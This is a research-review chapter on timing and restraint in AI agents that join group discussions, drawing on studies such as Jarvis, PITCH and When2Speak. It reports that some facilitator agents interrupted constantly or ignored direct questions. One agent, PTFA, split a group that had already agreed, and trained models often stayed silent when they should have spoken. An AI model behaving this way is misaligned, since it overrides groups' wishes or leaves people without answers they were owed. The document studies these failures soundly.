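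GUIDE's restraint may also have let more arithmetic errors through. In the negotiation, members of a winning coalition had to record how they would split a pot of money. Splits that fell short of the full pot rose from 3 of 130 agreements to 12 of 138. This could be chance, as the researchers tested several outcomes. Still, almost any group would want to know that its sums don't add up, and GUIDE rarely followed its rule for checking them. A general preference for silence shouldn't apply to errors like this, where p and B are both high and software can check the facts.

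### Jarvis, step by step

Before a meeting, the participants give a document to Jarvis, the speech agent by Oh and colleagues. Jarvis speaks without being asked only when they misstate or can't find something that the document can settle. It uses a small open-weight language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for each step that requires understanding language, and ordinary code to check the model's output. No single mistake by the model should be enough to make Jarvis speak.

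#### Spotting a problem

Jarvis first splits the document into numbered sentences. After each turn, a component called the monitor gives the discussion one of six statuses. If the committee were meeting by video with the suppliers' quotes as the document, the statuses would work like this:

| Status | Example | Can Jarvis speak? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | Marek says Arden charges 64,000 euros | Yes |
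| Missing fact | Nobody remembers Calder's delivery time, which is in its quote | Yes |
| Misattribution | Tom says Birch's quote promises free storage, but it doesn't | Yes |
| On track | Ruth gives Birch's price correctly | No |
| Off topic | Joy asks when the meeting ends | No |
| Unanswerable | Ines asks how Arden tests its boxes, but its quote gives only the defect rate | No |

For the first three statuses, the monitor also names the point at issue, such as "Arden's annual price", and gives the numbers of up to three sentences that settle it. The software uses those numbers to retrieve the sentences, so the model can't invent a quotation.

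#### Giving people time to fix it

In the self-repair check, a model reads the recent discussion and judges whether any participant has fixed the problem. Code then confirms that the right value appears in the last three turns, with any numbers matching exactly. Repeating the wrong figure or admitting that one can't remember doesn't count as a fix.

Jarvis keeps a ledger of open problems and counts how often the monitor detects each one. The count resets to zero when a turn handles the problem correctly and stays the same when a turn is about something else. The gate, which is ordinary code, lets Jarvis speak only if the count has reached two, the participants haven't fixed the problem, and Jarvis hasn't just dealt with it. After Jarvis or a participant resolves a problem, Jarvis normally doesn't raise it again for six turns.

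When Marek gives the wrong price, the count for Arden's price goes to one and Jarvis stays silent. If Joy then says that the quote gives 46,000, the problem is closed. If Tom instead says that 64,000 rules Arden out, the count reaches two and Jarvis prepares a correction. But if everyone accepts the figure without comment, the count stays at one and Jarvis drops the problem after ten turns without a mention, so the committee would vote based on the wrong price.

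A deployer should therefore add an exception that lets the agent raise any open problem before a vote. The count should perhaps also be higher in larger groups, where each false intervention does more harm. Jarvis uses the same setting for all group sizes.

#### Answering and taking the floor

Once the gate opens, the model writes an answer from the cited sentences. A correction can be at most 25 words, and Jarvis gives the page number so people can check it. If the model can't cite a valid sentence, Jarvis stays silent.

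Jarvis then waits for two seconds of silence, with nobody speaking and very little background sound. If it finds a newer problem in the meantime, the new answer replaces the old one. It stops talking when a participant speaks continuously for half a second. What it does next depends on how far it got:

- *Under 2 seconds*: it repeats the whole answer at the next opening.
- *From 2 to 5 seconds*: it resumes at the start of the interrupted sentence.
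- *Over 5 seconds*: it drops the rest, since people may have heard enough.

In a test with 54 interruptions, Jarvis stopped 51 times, usually in about half a second. With this feature switched off, it never stopped.

Jarvis can also raise its hand and wait for permission. If nobody lets it speak within 60 seconds, it lowers its hand and discards the answer.

### How well Jarvis chose its moments

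Oh and colleagues first tested Jarvis on synthetic discussions of 180 research papers. Each discussion has two simulated researchers and 24 planted events. Some events require Jarvis to speak, while others start the same way but the speakers solve the problem themselves. Without those matched cases, an agent could seem to time its comments well just because it rarely spoke.

| What happened | Events | What Jarvis did |
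|---|---|---|
| Speakers corrected their own error | 720 | Stayed silent in 97% |
| Speakers answered their own question | 720 | Stayed silent in 97% |
| Nobody answered a question that the paper settles | 1,800 | Spoke in 91% |
| Nobody corrected a false statement | 720 | Spoke in 77% |

When Jarvis spoke about an unanswered question or an uncorrected error, at least 95% of its contributions were correct or partly correct. Without the gate and the self-repair check, it stayed silent in only 16% of the cases where speakers corrected themselves and spoke before the correction in 80%.

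Waiting also led Jarvis to miss some errors. It stayed silent on 166 false statements, 44 of which the gate held back for another turn and never returned to. Of the 166, 117 were facts from a different paper that a speaker had attributed to this one, and 49 were changed numbers. Noticing that a fact was absent from a long document proved harder than noticing a changed number.

These tests probably overstate how well the design works. Whenever an error goes uncorrected, the second speaker accepts the false claim over the next two turns, which gives the monitor more chances to detect it. Real people often accept a claim without repeating it.

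The live study is a better guide. In 14 Zoom sessions, 23 participants discussed papers in groups of two or three, with a researcher who led the discussion and planted errors. Jarvis acted on 52 of the 84 planted errors (62%), 19 of the 32 errors that people made by accident (59%) and 84 of the 107 questions and gaps (79%). These rates are clearly worse than in the synthetic test, partly because the speech recognition garbled some words and some people hedged their guesses. But of Jarvis's 164 interventions, 148 were correct, 15 were partly correct and only one, which it never got to say aloud, was wrong.

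So Jarvis's mistakes were mostly missed interventions, and its silence didn't mean a statement was right. Committee members with such an agent should know this, or they may check each other's figures less than before.

#### Raising a hand

Ten participants preferred Jarvis to raise its hand, five preferred it to speak directly, and eight said it depended. On a five-point scale where higher means less intrusive, direct speech scored 3.57 and hand-raising 4.70. Everyone experienced direct speech first, so some of the difference may come from getting used to the agent. The researcher leading the session gave Jarvis permission to speak, so participants never had to decide whether to call on it or leave its hand up, a decision the pairs in the Lisa study found awkward.

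The typical wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits lasted over 50 seconds. In ten cases, a person stated the fact before Jarvis could, and its answer only repeated it. Sometimes this happened because people read the pending answer on the screen. That may be a good result, since the group got the fact without giving the agent a turn.

The study didn't settle how long an agent should wait before speaking. Participants' ratings showed no clear preference between a version that spoke after one detection and one that waited for three. Showing the source had a much clearer effect. When Jarvis displayed the cited passage on the screen, ratings of trust in its answers rose from 2.48 to 4.74 out of 5, though this feature always came later in the session. Of the 23 participants, 21 preferred to see the source.

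### When no document can settle the matter

Jarvis never estimates p, but checking claims against the document largely makes up for that. If Marek's figure contradicts Arden's quote and nobody has corrected it, the committee very probably wants to know. The software can also check whether the group has fixed the error by searching the last few turns for the quote's figure, "46,000". If the agent is wrong, perhaps because Marek has a newer price, members can look at the quote and see why.

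None of this helps if Marek and Ines disagree about whether a lower defect rate is worth another 2,000 euros a year. That question has no correct answer to search for, so the agent can't tell whether they have settled it or just stopped discussing it, and it can't cite a sentence that shows one of them to be wrong. Jarvis would rightly say nothing, but it would also say nothing if Ruth talked over Joy for half an hour.

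A facilitator like GUIDE's can act in such cases, but people often disagree about whether it should. Liu and colleagues asked 20 people to compare pairs of possible facilitator actions at 50 points in real discussions, including some where it stayed silent. Any two people gave the same answer only 47% of the time, with ties allowed. An agent can't be very confident that a group wants a message if its members would disagree about it. More training won't remove that problem, but asking a particular committee about its preferences might reduce it.

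Horvitz's advice for uncertain cases was to do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user choose the day. For the committee's agent, doing less could mean asking whether anyone has more to say about defect rates, without proposing how much they should count.

The agent may be most useful when it asks for a fact that it doesn't have. The quotes don't mention that Arden handled a recall well at Joy's last employer, so the agent can't learn this by checking documents. But it can ask all five members to share any facts that the others may not know. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that asking would bring out a decisive fact, that such a fact would be worth 30 points to the committee, and that a fruitless request would do 5 points of harm. Asking is worthwhile if the chance is above 5/35, or about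 14%, so a 20% chance is enough. These numbers are guesses, and the agent can't check them against any document. Once the members have answered, a second request is much less likely to reveal anything new, so the agent should ask only once, well before Friday's vote.

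## Choosing how the agent speaks

When the agent asks the committee for facts that haven't come up yet, it can post in the channel, message each member privately or get Ruth to ask on its behalf. The request can be one line or a long paragraph. The agent can also ask permission before sending some messages. These choices affect whether people respond, whether they feel singled out and who sees the answer.

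### How long and how often

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. In this hidden-profile task, the full set of 30 facts favoured Eldoron, but each person's own facts favoured Myloria. Some groups had no help, others saw a single opening message urging people to share what they knew, and the rest had either an untrained human facilitator or one running on GPT-4o. Both had to make sure everyone was heard and keep track of pros and cons, and neither had any facts about the cities. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

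The AI got its groups to mention 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI's groups, compared with 39% of groups without help.

This didn't lead to better decisions. Of the groups with the AI, 23% chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance. If the groups with the AI had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron. Across the whole experiment, choices followed the facts about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, more closely than the facts about Eldoron. So an agent that only draws out facts may not change people's first impressions.

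Participants rated the AI better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information. They also found it more distracting, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, although neither kind of facilitator scored badly. The length of the AI's messages is a likely reason. The AI posted seven messages per discussion and the humans posted nine, but the AI's messages averaged 79 words and the humans' averaged 9. At 240 words a minute, each member would spend more than two minutes of a ten-minute discussion reading the AI's roughly 550 words, compared with about 20 seconds for the human facilitator's 80.

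The schedule probably made this worse, because a message was due every 90 seconds whether or not it was useful. Participants complained of repetition, broken flow and feeling rushed. The AI also addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants said this got quiet members talking, but one felt "like it singled me out". The AI and human facilitators' messages differed in length, timing and use of names, so the experiment can't show which difference bothered participants most.

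Shorter messages might also be less useful, since people valued the summaries. The committee can largely avoid this by having the agent keep its summary in a pinned document, which members can open when they want. Unprompted posts in the channel can then stay under 25 words, the limit for corrections by the meeting agent Jarvis.

### The whole group, one person or a go-between

*How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2022) compared different ways of prompting quiet members. The bot predates today's LLM agents and used fixed templates. Each of 42 groups of three to six strangers had 30 minutes to write a bake sale slogan in a text chat. Every six minutes, the bot picked whoever had contributed least and sent one of several kinds of message. The researchers measured how unequal participation was from 0 to 1, where 0 means everyone contributed equally. Participants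 rated embarrassment and intrusiveness out of 7.

| Message | Inequality | Embarrassment | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, naming the quiet member | 0.19 | 3.91 | 3.75 |
| Private, naming the quiet member | 0.11 | 3.38 | 2.89 |
| Public, addressed to everyone | 0.10 | 3.58 | 4.06 |
| Private, but worded as if to everyone | 0.13 | 3.23 | 3.76 |
| General remark about balanced participation | 0.15 | 4.12 | 4.34 |

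Naming the quiet member in public worked worst. Twenty people listed embarrassment and withdrawal among its drawbacks, and the researchers suspect that some members replied once and then withdrew.

Do and colleagues recommend the private message to a named person as best overall. But the public message to everyone made participation just as even, and 20 people liked its openness. Twelve said the private message was easy to ignore, and eight disliked its lack of transparency. Only seven groups tried each version, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one version works better than another.

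These results seem to conflict with those of Alsobay and colleagues, whose AI named people in public and still got more of them to contribute. The tasks may explain the difference. In the city task, everyone had a list of facts on the screen, so a person the AI called on usually had something to add, whereas in the slogan task they had to think of an idea. Alsobay and colleagues also didn't test private messages, which might have worked even better.

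Like the people with the lists, Joy has a fact that nobody else has. But the participants in both experiments were strangers using nicknames. Joy would be answering in front of her director and would see everyone again on Monday, so calling on her publicly is riskier. It seems better to ask all five members in the channel first, then privately ask anyone who has still said little.

An agent can also use a go-between. In another version of the slogan study, the bot privately asked the most active member to bring in the quiet one. Participants found this less intrusive and less embarrassing than having the bot name the quiet member in public. The private request didn't make participation more even, partly because some go-betweens ignored it, and some people found the role awkward.

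In the committee, this would mean that the agent tells a colleague that Joy has said too little, and Joy wouldn't know that the invitation to speak had started with the agent. The agent could be more open by asking Ruth in the channel whether she wants to hear from everyone before the vote. Ruth can then decide how to do it.

### Asking before acting

In *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that checks with quiet members before it acts for them. Their "virtual co-host" joined video meetings and timed how long each person spoke. No later than halfway through the meeting, it privately asked everyone with below-average speaking time whether they had felt able to express themselves, whether other members' behaviour had inhibited them, and whether they wanted to send the host anonymous feedback.

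If someone reported a problem, the co-host privately sent the host some advice and a chart of speaking times. If the problem was other members' behaviour, it also told whoever had spoken most to let others contribute. It sent each message only after the recipient's microphone had been quiet for five seconds.

The study had 68 participants in 12 groups. Each group ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving at sea. The co-host was present in seven groups, and the researchers interviewed 18 people who had interacted with it.

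Almost all the interviewees preferred to be asked first. They worried that software would misread their silence, but even when told to imagine that it could read them perfectly, they still wanted to be asked. "I like retaining agency," one said. Of the 17 people the co-host questioned, four found it distracting and ten did not.

Their patience was limited, though. Fourteen answered at least one question, eleven the first two and seven all three. Only one wrote feedback for the host. Houtti and colleagues therefore recommend yes-or-no questions and advise against making help depend on answers to every question.

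The criticism that followed had little effect. One host did 68.7% of the talking and finished the meeting in about 13 minutes, compared with a median of 28. That host said a quiet member would have spoken if they had something to say. Of the three heaviest talkers interviewed, two had missed all the co-host's messages. The third read them and said, "I feel like I'm being fair to people and asking for input." Another person in the same meeting said the discussion was rushed and left little room for disagreement.

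Some hosts may have been right to dismiss the criticism. In the first five groups with a co-host, members' answers triggered the criticism only twice, once because of an input error. The researchers then added two groups in which they sent it regardless of members' answers. But the third talker's case suggests that people also dismiss criticism when a colleague really is frustrated.

Houtti and colleagues think the main reason is that software exerts little social pressure. They suggest warning people that private criticism will become public if they ignore it, or telling them that the agent is acting for another member. Neither option suits the committee, because a threat to expose somebody would make the agent look partial, and with only five members, saying that a colleague has complained would nearly identify who it was.

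The agent can avoid the problem by not criticising anyone. If it asks every member to post one reason before the vote, Joy gets a chance to contribute, and Tom doesn't have to accept that he talks too much. The slogan study gives this some support, since its public message to everyone worked as well as the private one.

Whom the agent asks for permission also matters. The co-host asked the people it wanted to help, not those it was about to criticise. If the committee's agent asked Marek for permission to correct his price, he could block information the other four need.

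Groups with the co-host rated their communication better and reported fewer problems with status, but the researchers saw no improvement in how people behaved. The result was much the same when they left out the groups that had received criticism, so the co-host's presence or its questions may have been enough to make people feel better. The researchers also counted members of the same group as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. A deployer can't assume from higher satisfaction that quiet members are getting a fairer hearing.

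### Help that the others can't see

Private messages spare people embarrassment, but they also give some members help that the others don't know about. Suppose Tom privately asks the agent when the quotes expire and learns that Calder's expires on Thursday, which could decide the vote. Under its role statement, the agent would tell the other members the same thing if they asked, but they have no reason to ask.

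*CHOIR* (2025) reports a related problem from a month-long field study in which 21 people in four research labs used a chatbot that drew on their lab's documents. They asked 107 questions, but they asked them privately, so the lab directors had trouble seeing what the documents didn't cover.

When the agent gives a member a fact about a supplier, it can also add that fact to a shared list, without saying who asked. It can keep explanations of terms private. Making every question public would also solve the problem, but Joy might then stop asking what payment terms mean. The role statement should describe this arrangement in advance. With five members, someone may still guess who asked, so the agent could update the list once a day and again before any vote.

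Corrections are harder, but the agent should correct public errors in public and spare Marek's feelings through its wording. A private message would save him some embarrassment and let him fix the mistake himself, which is how people usually handle mistakes in conversation. But the whole committee has seen the wrong price of 64,000 euros, and Tom has already ruled Arden out because of it. Marek also prefers Birch, so he has a reason to ignore a private message. If he does, only he and the agent will know that the price is wrong.

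Private invitations carry less risk because they contain no information about the suppliers, but the rest of the group should still know that the agent sends them. In the slogan study, the researchers showed everyone the bot's private messages after the discussion. The committee's agent could publish the wording and number of its private invitations after the vote, without names, to avoid embarrassing Joy.

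### Letting members adjust the agent

No single setting is likely to suit all five members. Johnson and colleagues report that preferences about Koala, the agent for group brainstorming, varied by person, group and task. *ChatMuse* (2026), a study of an agent for face-to-face conversations, suggests that an agent may need to be more active at some stages of a discussion than at others.

In research published in 2025, Stephanie Houde and colleagues tested two versions of an AI agent called Koala in Slack. OwnYourAI's *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, a vendor's summary of their paper, reports that 72% of participants in the first study preferred an agent that only reacted to them. Some tried to quieten Koala with messages such as "koala - leave the rest to us".

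The second version spoke less and came with a settings panel. According to OwnYourAI, the panel let people:

- turn a setting for Koala's activity on or off
- set how valuable a contribution had to be before Koala posted it
- choose whether its replies went in the channel or a thread
- change how its messages were displayed

Participants rated the controls 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness, and no group switched to the purely reactive mode. A vendor's summary is a weak source for exact figures, but the list of controls is useful. The committee's agent should also obey a plain request to be quiet, since people will type one before they look for a settings panel.

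Giving people controls can also worsen their experience of the group. In *Inform, Explain, or Control* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2023), 163 people worked in groups with a bot that asked quiet members to contribute more. Participants who could adjust how sensitively the bot judged their own contributions rated their group experience 15% lower than the others did. Another version explained its judgment by telling people how many messages and different words they had written, and those people reported understanding the bot 29% better. In groups with a third version, which told people that the bot was 77% accurate, members participated 28% less.

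People may have liked one set of controls and not the other because the two do different things. Koala's panel changed how the agent spoke to the group, while the bot's setting let people change how it judged them, so a quiet member could turn down the sensitivity instead of contributing. The committee should be able to change how the agent speaks but not how it judges them. When the agent privately invites Joy to contribute, it should also give the reason, such as "You haven't posted about the suppliers yet."

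If members disagree about how useful an optional message must be before the agent sends it, the agent can use the median of their settings. If they choose 40, 50, 60, 80 and 90 out of 100, the threshold is 60, and the member who chose 90 can't raise it by choosing 100. The threshold shouldn't apply to price corrections, which follow the published list of figures.

### When the agent was wrong

An agent's apology may not undo a wrong message. In *To Err is AI*, a 2023 experiment with 175 people by Do, Kong and colleagues, a bot assessed contributions in groups writing an advertisement. In some groups, it told every member that they had contributed too little. In others, it found no fault with anyone, although the researchers had planted an automated member who barely spoke.

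People the bot had criticised rated their willingness to use it at 2.7 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the groups where it found no fault. They also contributed more, so a deployer that counts only messages could mistake false criticism for success. The comparison gives little evidence about staying silent, because the bot that found no fault was in effect praising everyone.

Other groups had a version of the bot that asked members to rate their own contributions and apologised if they disagreed with its criticism. This improved ratings of the discussion, and the gap between criticised and uncriticised groups was no longer significant. But willingness to use the bot rose only from 2.7 to 2.8. The agent should therefore have stronger evidence to comment on a person than to quote a document.

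Do and colleagues also warn that a bot can seem unreliable if it reverses its judgment whenever a user objects. Suppose the agent corrects the price, and Marek replies that Arden phoned that morning with a new one. The agent can write in the same thread, "The written quote is 46,000 euros. Marek reports a new price of 64,000 by phone. Can Arden confirm it in writing?" It shouldn't insist on the old figure or simply accept the new one.

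### What each message should look like

When the agent corrects a figure, it always gives the one in the document and asks if there is anything newer. Giving the figure saves five people from looking it up, and asking the question lets Marek explain. If the agent replies in a thread, the correction stays next to the mistake and doesn't push Ines's message up the screen. But members who don't open the thread will miss it, so the agent should also post it in the channel if anyone has relied on the wrong figure.

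An offer suits longer material that members may not need, such as a table of delivery times. It works like Jarvis's raised hand, except that the agent should say what it has. Any member can accept, and nobody has to reply to decline.

Reactions take up the least space but are easy to misread. A thumbs-up from the agent on Ines's message about Arden's defect rate might mean "received", but Marek could take it as support for Arden. The agent should use at most one symbol, with a published meaning such as "I've added this to the summary", and use it for every supplier.

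For the committee, these choices come out as follows.

| Situation | Where | Form | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's figure contradicts a written quote | Thread, and also the channel if anyone has relied on the figure | Statement naming the document, then a question | No |
| Ruth is about to call the vote and an error still stands | Channel | Same as above | No |
| Members may know facts that nobody has mentioned | Channel, addressed to all five | One question covering all three suppliers | No |
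| Some members have still said little | Private message to each of them | Invitation that gives the reason and asks, yes or no, whether they want more room to speak | This message does the asking |
| A quiet member wants more room | Channel, addressed to all five | Request for one reason from everyone before the vote | Yes, the quiet member |
| A long comparison might help | Channel, with the comparison in a thread | One-line offer | Yes, and any member can accept |
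| A member privately asks what a term means | Private reply | Short explanation | No |
| A member privately asks for a fact about a supplier | Private reply and the shared list | The fact and its source, without the member's name on the list | No, but the role statement gives notice |
| Thursday's summary is ready | Pinned document | One-line notice with a link | No |
| The agent has made a mistake | Wherever the mistake appeared | The corrected fact and its source | No |

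## Measuring whether the agent interrupts

An agent's correction can be short, polite and posted in the right thread, but still come when the committee doesn't want to be interrupted. To measure how often this happens, a tester compares when the agent spoke with an answer key of when it should have spoken. Researchers have built these answer keys in four ways.

### Who decides when the agent should have spoken

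Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, find three of the four in earlier research. One is based on escalation, and assumes that a facilitator should step in at the point where the discussion would otherwise turn hostile or fall apart. This is easy to measure on some platforms, such as Wikipedia, where a tester can look for when editors asked for arbitration. But the answer key omits the best interventions, because they prevent the quarrels that testers look for. Many good reasons to speak also have nothing to do with quarrels, such as correcting Marek when he gave the wrong price for Arden.

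A tester can instead treat every point where a trained facilitator spoke as a point where the agent should speak. This covers more of a facilitator's work, but it also counts courtesies such as "Thank you, Joe" as interventions. Tsirmpas and colleagues combined nine collections of discussions, from policy forums to radio debates, into a corpus called PEFK. Professional facilitators wrote about a third of the comments in nearly all the parts of PEFK that identify them. An agent that matched that share would post about half as many messages as the five committee members combined.

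Outsiders can also read a transcript and judge whether it needed an intervention. This works for any transcript, but readers notice different things. In one excerpt about the First World War, half the readers wanted to encourage the speakers' polite hedging and the other half wanted to discourage their growing hostility. Outsiders also don't know what happened outside the transcript, such as that Tom had already opened Arden's quote and was about to post the right price.

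The remaining option is to ask the people who were in the conversation. They know what they would have welcomed, including information that nobody gave them. This standard is also the closest to the definition of a false intervention. But participants judge afterwards, when they know how the discussion went, and they may have a stake in the answer. Marek, for example, prefers Birch, so he might call a correction in Arden's favour unwelcome regardless of its timing.

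### PITCH: asking the participants

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, based a test called PITCH on participants' own judgments. They put 89 people into groups of two to four for 35 typed conversations, each lasting 15 to 25 minutes. The groups planned something, such as a trip, in 14 conversations and discussed research, mostly on computing and AI, in the other 21.

Afterwards, the participants reread their conversation and wrote factual messages that could have helped, using search and AI drafting tools if they wished. They wrote 384 messages, typically about 67 words long. Software removed phrases such as "as you mentioned earlier", which would have revealed where in the conversation a message belonged.

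The members of each group then judged its messages. For each message, they marked the ideal turn and an acceptable window, from the first turn where it would be relevant to the last where it would still be useful. They could also say that a message should not appear at all. Finally, they saw each other's answers and could change their own, though they kept the same ideal turn in 85% of the cases they revisited. PITCH has 1,091 judgments in total.

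Groups agreed on the exact ideal turn for only 30% of messages. But for 77%, at least one turn fell within everyone's window, and the overlap was typically three turns long. Some messages had two good moments. One suggestion about snacks would have fit both when food first came up and much later, when the group returned to it. A test that accepts only one turn per message would therefore count many welcome messages as mistakes.

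#### Live and with hindsight

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them both with and without extended reasoning. In the live version, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to post the message, and its first decision to post was final. In an easier version, it could also see the next five turns, and in the easiest, it read the whole transcript and picked a turn. Lay people recruited online also did the live version.

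| Who placed the messages | At someone's ideal turn | In someone's window | In everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random choice of turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The last column covers only the messages that had a shared window. When the models had the whole transcript, their placements suited the group about as well as a participant's own did. They could recognise where a message belonged after seeing the conversation, but couldn't anticipate it. A tester who gives an agent complete transcripts and asks where it would have spoken will greatly overestimate how well it will do in the channel.

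In live conversations, almost all of the models' timing errors came from speaking too early. Models posted 46.4% of messages before anyone's window had opened and only 1.0% after every window had closed. On average, they spoke 27% of the way through the conversation, while participants chose points about halfway through.

Part of this bias arises because the model makes a new decision after every turn. Suppose it should output "no" at each of the 20 turns before the window opens, but has a 3% chance of wrongly outputting "yes" at each one, independently of the others. Its chance of reaching the window without a mistake is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so it will be too early about 46% of the time. The committee's agent has the same problem, because it can't take back a message that five people have read.

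Lay people were also early in 39.7% of cases, so the task is hard for anyone who can't see what comes next. Their small lead over the models is weak evidence that people are better at it. The paper gives the number of lay placements as both 192 and 331, and even with 331, the margin of error on the lay average of 23.7% is nearly five points. The lay people could also earn a bonus for good timing. The models varied widely. gpt-oss-120b chose someone's ideal turn 6.2% of the time, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so 32.8% of the time, which is above the lay average.

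#### Relevance without patience

Wang and colleagues also had a language model classify 4,349 explanations that models gave in the live version. Of the reasons for posting, 92.8% were only that the message fitted the current topic and 7.0% were that this was a good moment. Only 0.14% mentioned waiting for a better one. A model that checks only for relevance will not compare posting now with waiting, which mattered in the earlier example of Marek's price, where a correction was relevant straight away but it was better to wait.

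However, the reasons a model writes may not be what drove its choice. The instructions also encouraged this kind of answer, since they told each model that it held helpful information and asked only whether to post it now. Wang and colleagues did not test instructions that asked about later moments, so it isn't clear how much a better prompt would help.

#### What PITCH leaves out

PITCH provides much more evidence about when to send a message than about whether to send it. Only 44 of the 1,091 judgments (4%) were that a message should not appear at all, which is unsurprising because participants wrote the messages to be helpful. A real agent will draft many messages that nobody wants.

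The participants also knew how the conversation turned out. Someone who remembers discussing hotels at turn 40 will put the hotel prices there, but an agent at turn 10 can't know that the subject will come up. Some of the models' failures are therefore failures to predict where the conversation would go. Because the transcripts are fixed, the test also can't show whether a message would have improved the discussion or derailed it. The groups were small and fairly equal, with many members from universities, and none had to make a decision in front of a superior, such as choosing a supplier with their director present.

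### Agents that rarely keep quiet

In the survey by Tsirmpas and colleagues, ten researchers in computational social science read six-comment excerpts from discussions. They rated whether, as facilitators, they would encourage some behaviour, discourage some or leave the discussion alone. Most of them chose to leave most excerpts alone. Six open models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families intervened much more often, frequently to encourage people in discussions the researchers considered neutral. In 36 of the 721 usable excerpts, none of the researchers agreed with the majority of the models.

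The ten people had trained in facilitation methods for the study, but they weren't professional facilitators. Their printed guidelines warned that people dislike a moderator who intervenes too much, while the models' prompts didn't. That difference could explain some of the gap, but explicitly asking for restraint doesn't always work.

Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, told facilitator agents to act only when necessary. After each comment in a simulated online argument, the agent could reply or stay silent. Agents built on five of the six models, all but the larger Qwen model, replied at nearly every opportunity, whichever facilitation strategy they had. Many comments may have called for a response, because the researchers had told some simulated participants to act as trolls. Qwen's simulated arguments were milder, which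 the researchers think explains its restraint. The instruction therefore had little effect in hostile discussions, but agents might follow it better in a polite committee.

In a test with people, an AI agent spoke both too much and too little. In *Facilitating Automated Online Consensus Building through Parallel Thinking* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), 16 groups of three each held two 20-minute text discussions to choose a film or a shared activity. In one discussion, the facilitator was PTFA, an agent that ran on OpenAI's models and had six roles, such as asking about feelings or suggesting ideas. Every 30 seconds, the software gave the agent a chance to speak. If the discussion was going well, the agent was supposed to write "Good", which the software hid.

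PTFA replied after every comment in some discussions, but in others it stayed silent for long periods or ignored direct questions. In one session, it first spoke eight minutes in, to "start" a discussion that had already produced many ideas. It also kept asking for more suggestions until the end, when it should have been helping people agree. One group had already reached a consensus when PTFA proposed new ideas. These divided the group, which ran out of time to agree again.

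In their other discussion, the groups got three fixed messages: an opening request for ideas, a suggestion after ten minutes to reconsider them, and a reminder with three minutes left. Participants were more positive about how this simple facilitator helped them decide. Its messages didn't respond to what anyone said, but it never asked for new films in the last minute. Any test of an agent's timing should include a comparison like this, because a more elaborate agent may do worse than fixed messages sent on a timer.

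PTFA's results also show why an average message count can mislead. An agent that posts 20 times in one discussion and never in the next averages ten, which may look reasonable even though the agent failed both groups.

### Agents that stay silent too often

Training can overcorrect an agent's habit of speaking too much. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) had language models write about 16,000 conversations with two to six speakers and an AI agent. The conversations contain about 217,000 points where the agent either speaks or stays silent, and it speaks at about 14% of them. The researchers then trained several models to copy these decisions.

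Before training, Llama 3.1 8B spoke at 73% of the turns where it should have stayed silent and missed 13% of those where it should have spoken. After training, it wrongly spoke at only 4% but missed 52%. The other models that learned the task also missed about half, and versions that had to write the message as well as decide when to speak missed 74% to 79%. Two smaller models never spoke.

Nama and colleagues trained Llama further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions. This cut its missed turns to 19%, but it now spoke at 23% of the turns where it should have stayed silent. Half of the training examples in this stage called for speech. When they used the natural mix of speech and silence instead, the model quickly stopped speaking altogether.

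### Why agents fail in both directions

Training explains much of this. Developers train chat models to reply to a user who is waiting for an answer, so a model placed in a group tends to reply there too. The *When2Speak* examples teach a model to stay silent, because silence is the right choice in 86% of them. How talkative an agent is depends largely on the mix of training examples and on which mistakes the training penalizes more.

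The wording of the task also affects the results. In a second task, Tsirmpas and colleagues asked the six models from their survey to predict whether a professional facilitator would speak next. This time the models' results differed. OLMo 3 7B predicted almost every point where a facilitator spoke, because it nearly always answered yes. Qwen 2.5 32B predicted about a tenth of them. A model that stepped in too often in someone else's test may not do so in the committee's channel, so the deployer needs to test it with the agent's real instructions.

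An agent's role can lead it to speak too often or too little. A facilitator is told to summarise, encourage and ask for ideas, and it could do one of these at almost any moment. A delegate, which speaks for an absent member, may stay silent when it should speak. If Tom's delegate knows only what he wrote about pallets, it has good reason to keep quiet when the others discuss payment terms. But if it also says nothing when Ruth asks whether everyone can accept Arden, they may take its silence as Tom's consent. When PTFA ignored questions, it was a nuisance to people choosing a film, but a delegate that ignores a question can leave its owner without a say in the decision.

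Testers should therefore judge each role by its most harmful mistake. For a delegate, they should separately count the direct questions it failed to answer, including those it should have answered with "I don't know". For a facilitator, unwanted prompts matter more. For a fact-checking agent like Jarvis, which mostly failed by missing errors, they should mainly count the errors it left uncorrected.

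### What simulated groups add and hide

Simulated discussions are cheap and repeatable. Tsirmpas and colleagues estimate that their main simulations cost about $59, compared with $16,758 for the same discussions with human participants. The simulations made the facilitators' constant replies obvious without taking up people's time. A tester can also plant an error at a known point, then run a second version in which a member corrects it, to see whether the agent waits for the correction.

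But simulated participants have the same habits as the agent. In the same study, those who could choose to speak or stay silent spoke 97.3% of the time. A group like that has almost no quiet members for the agent to invite into the conversation, or pauses for it to leave unfilled. It also can't show how much a third reminder would irritate Ines.

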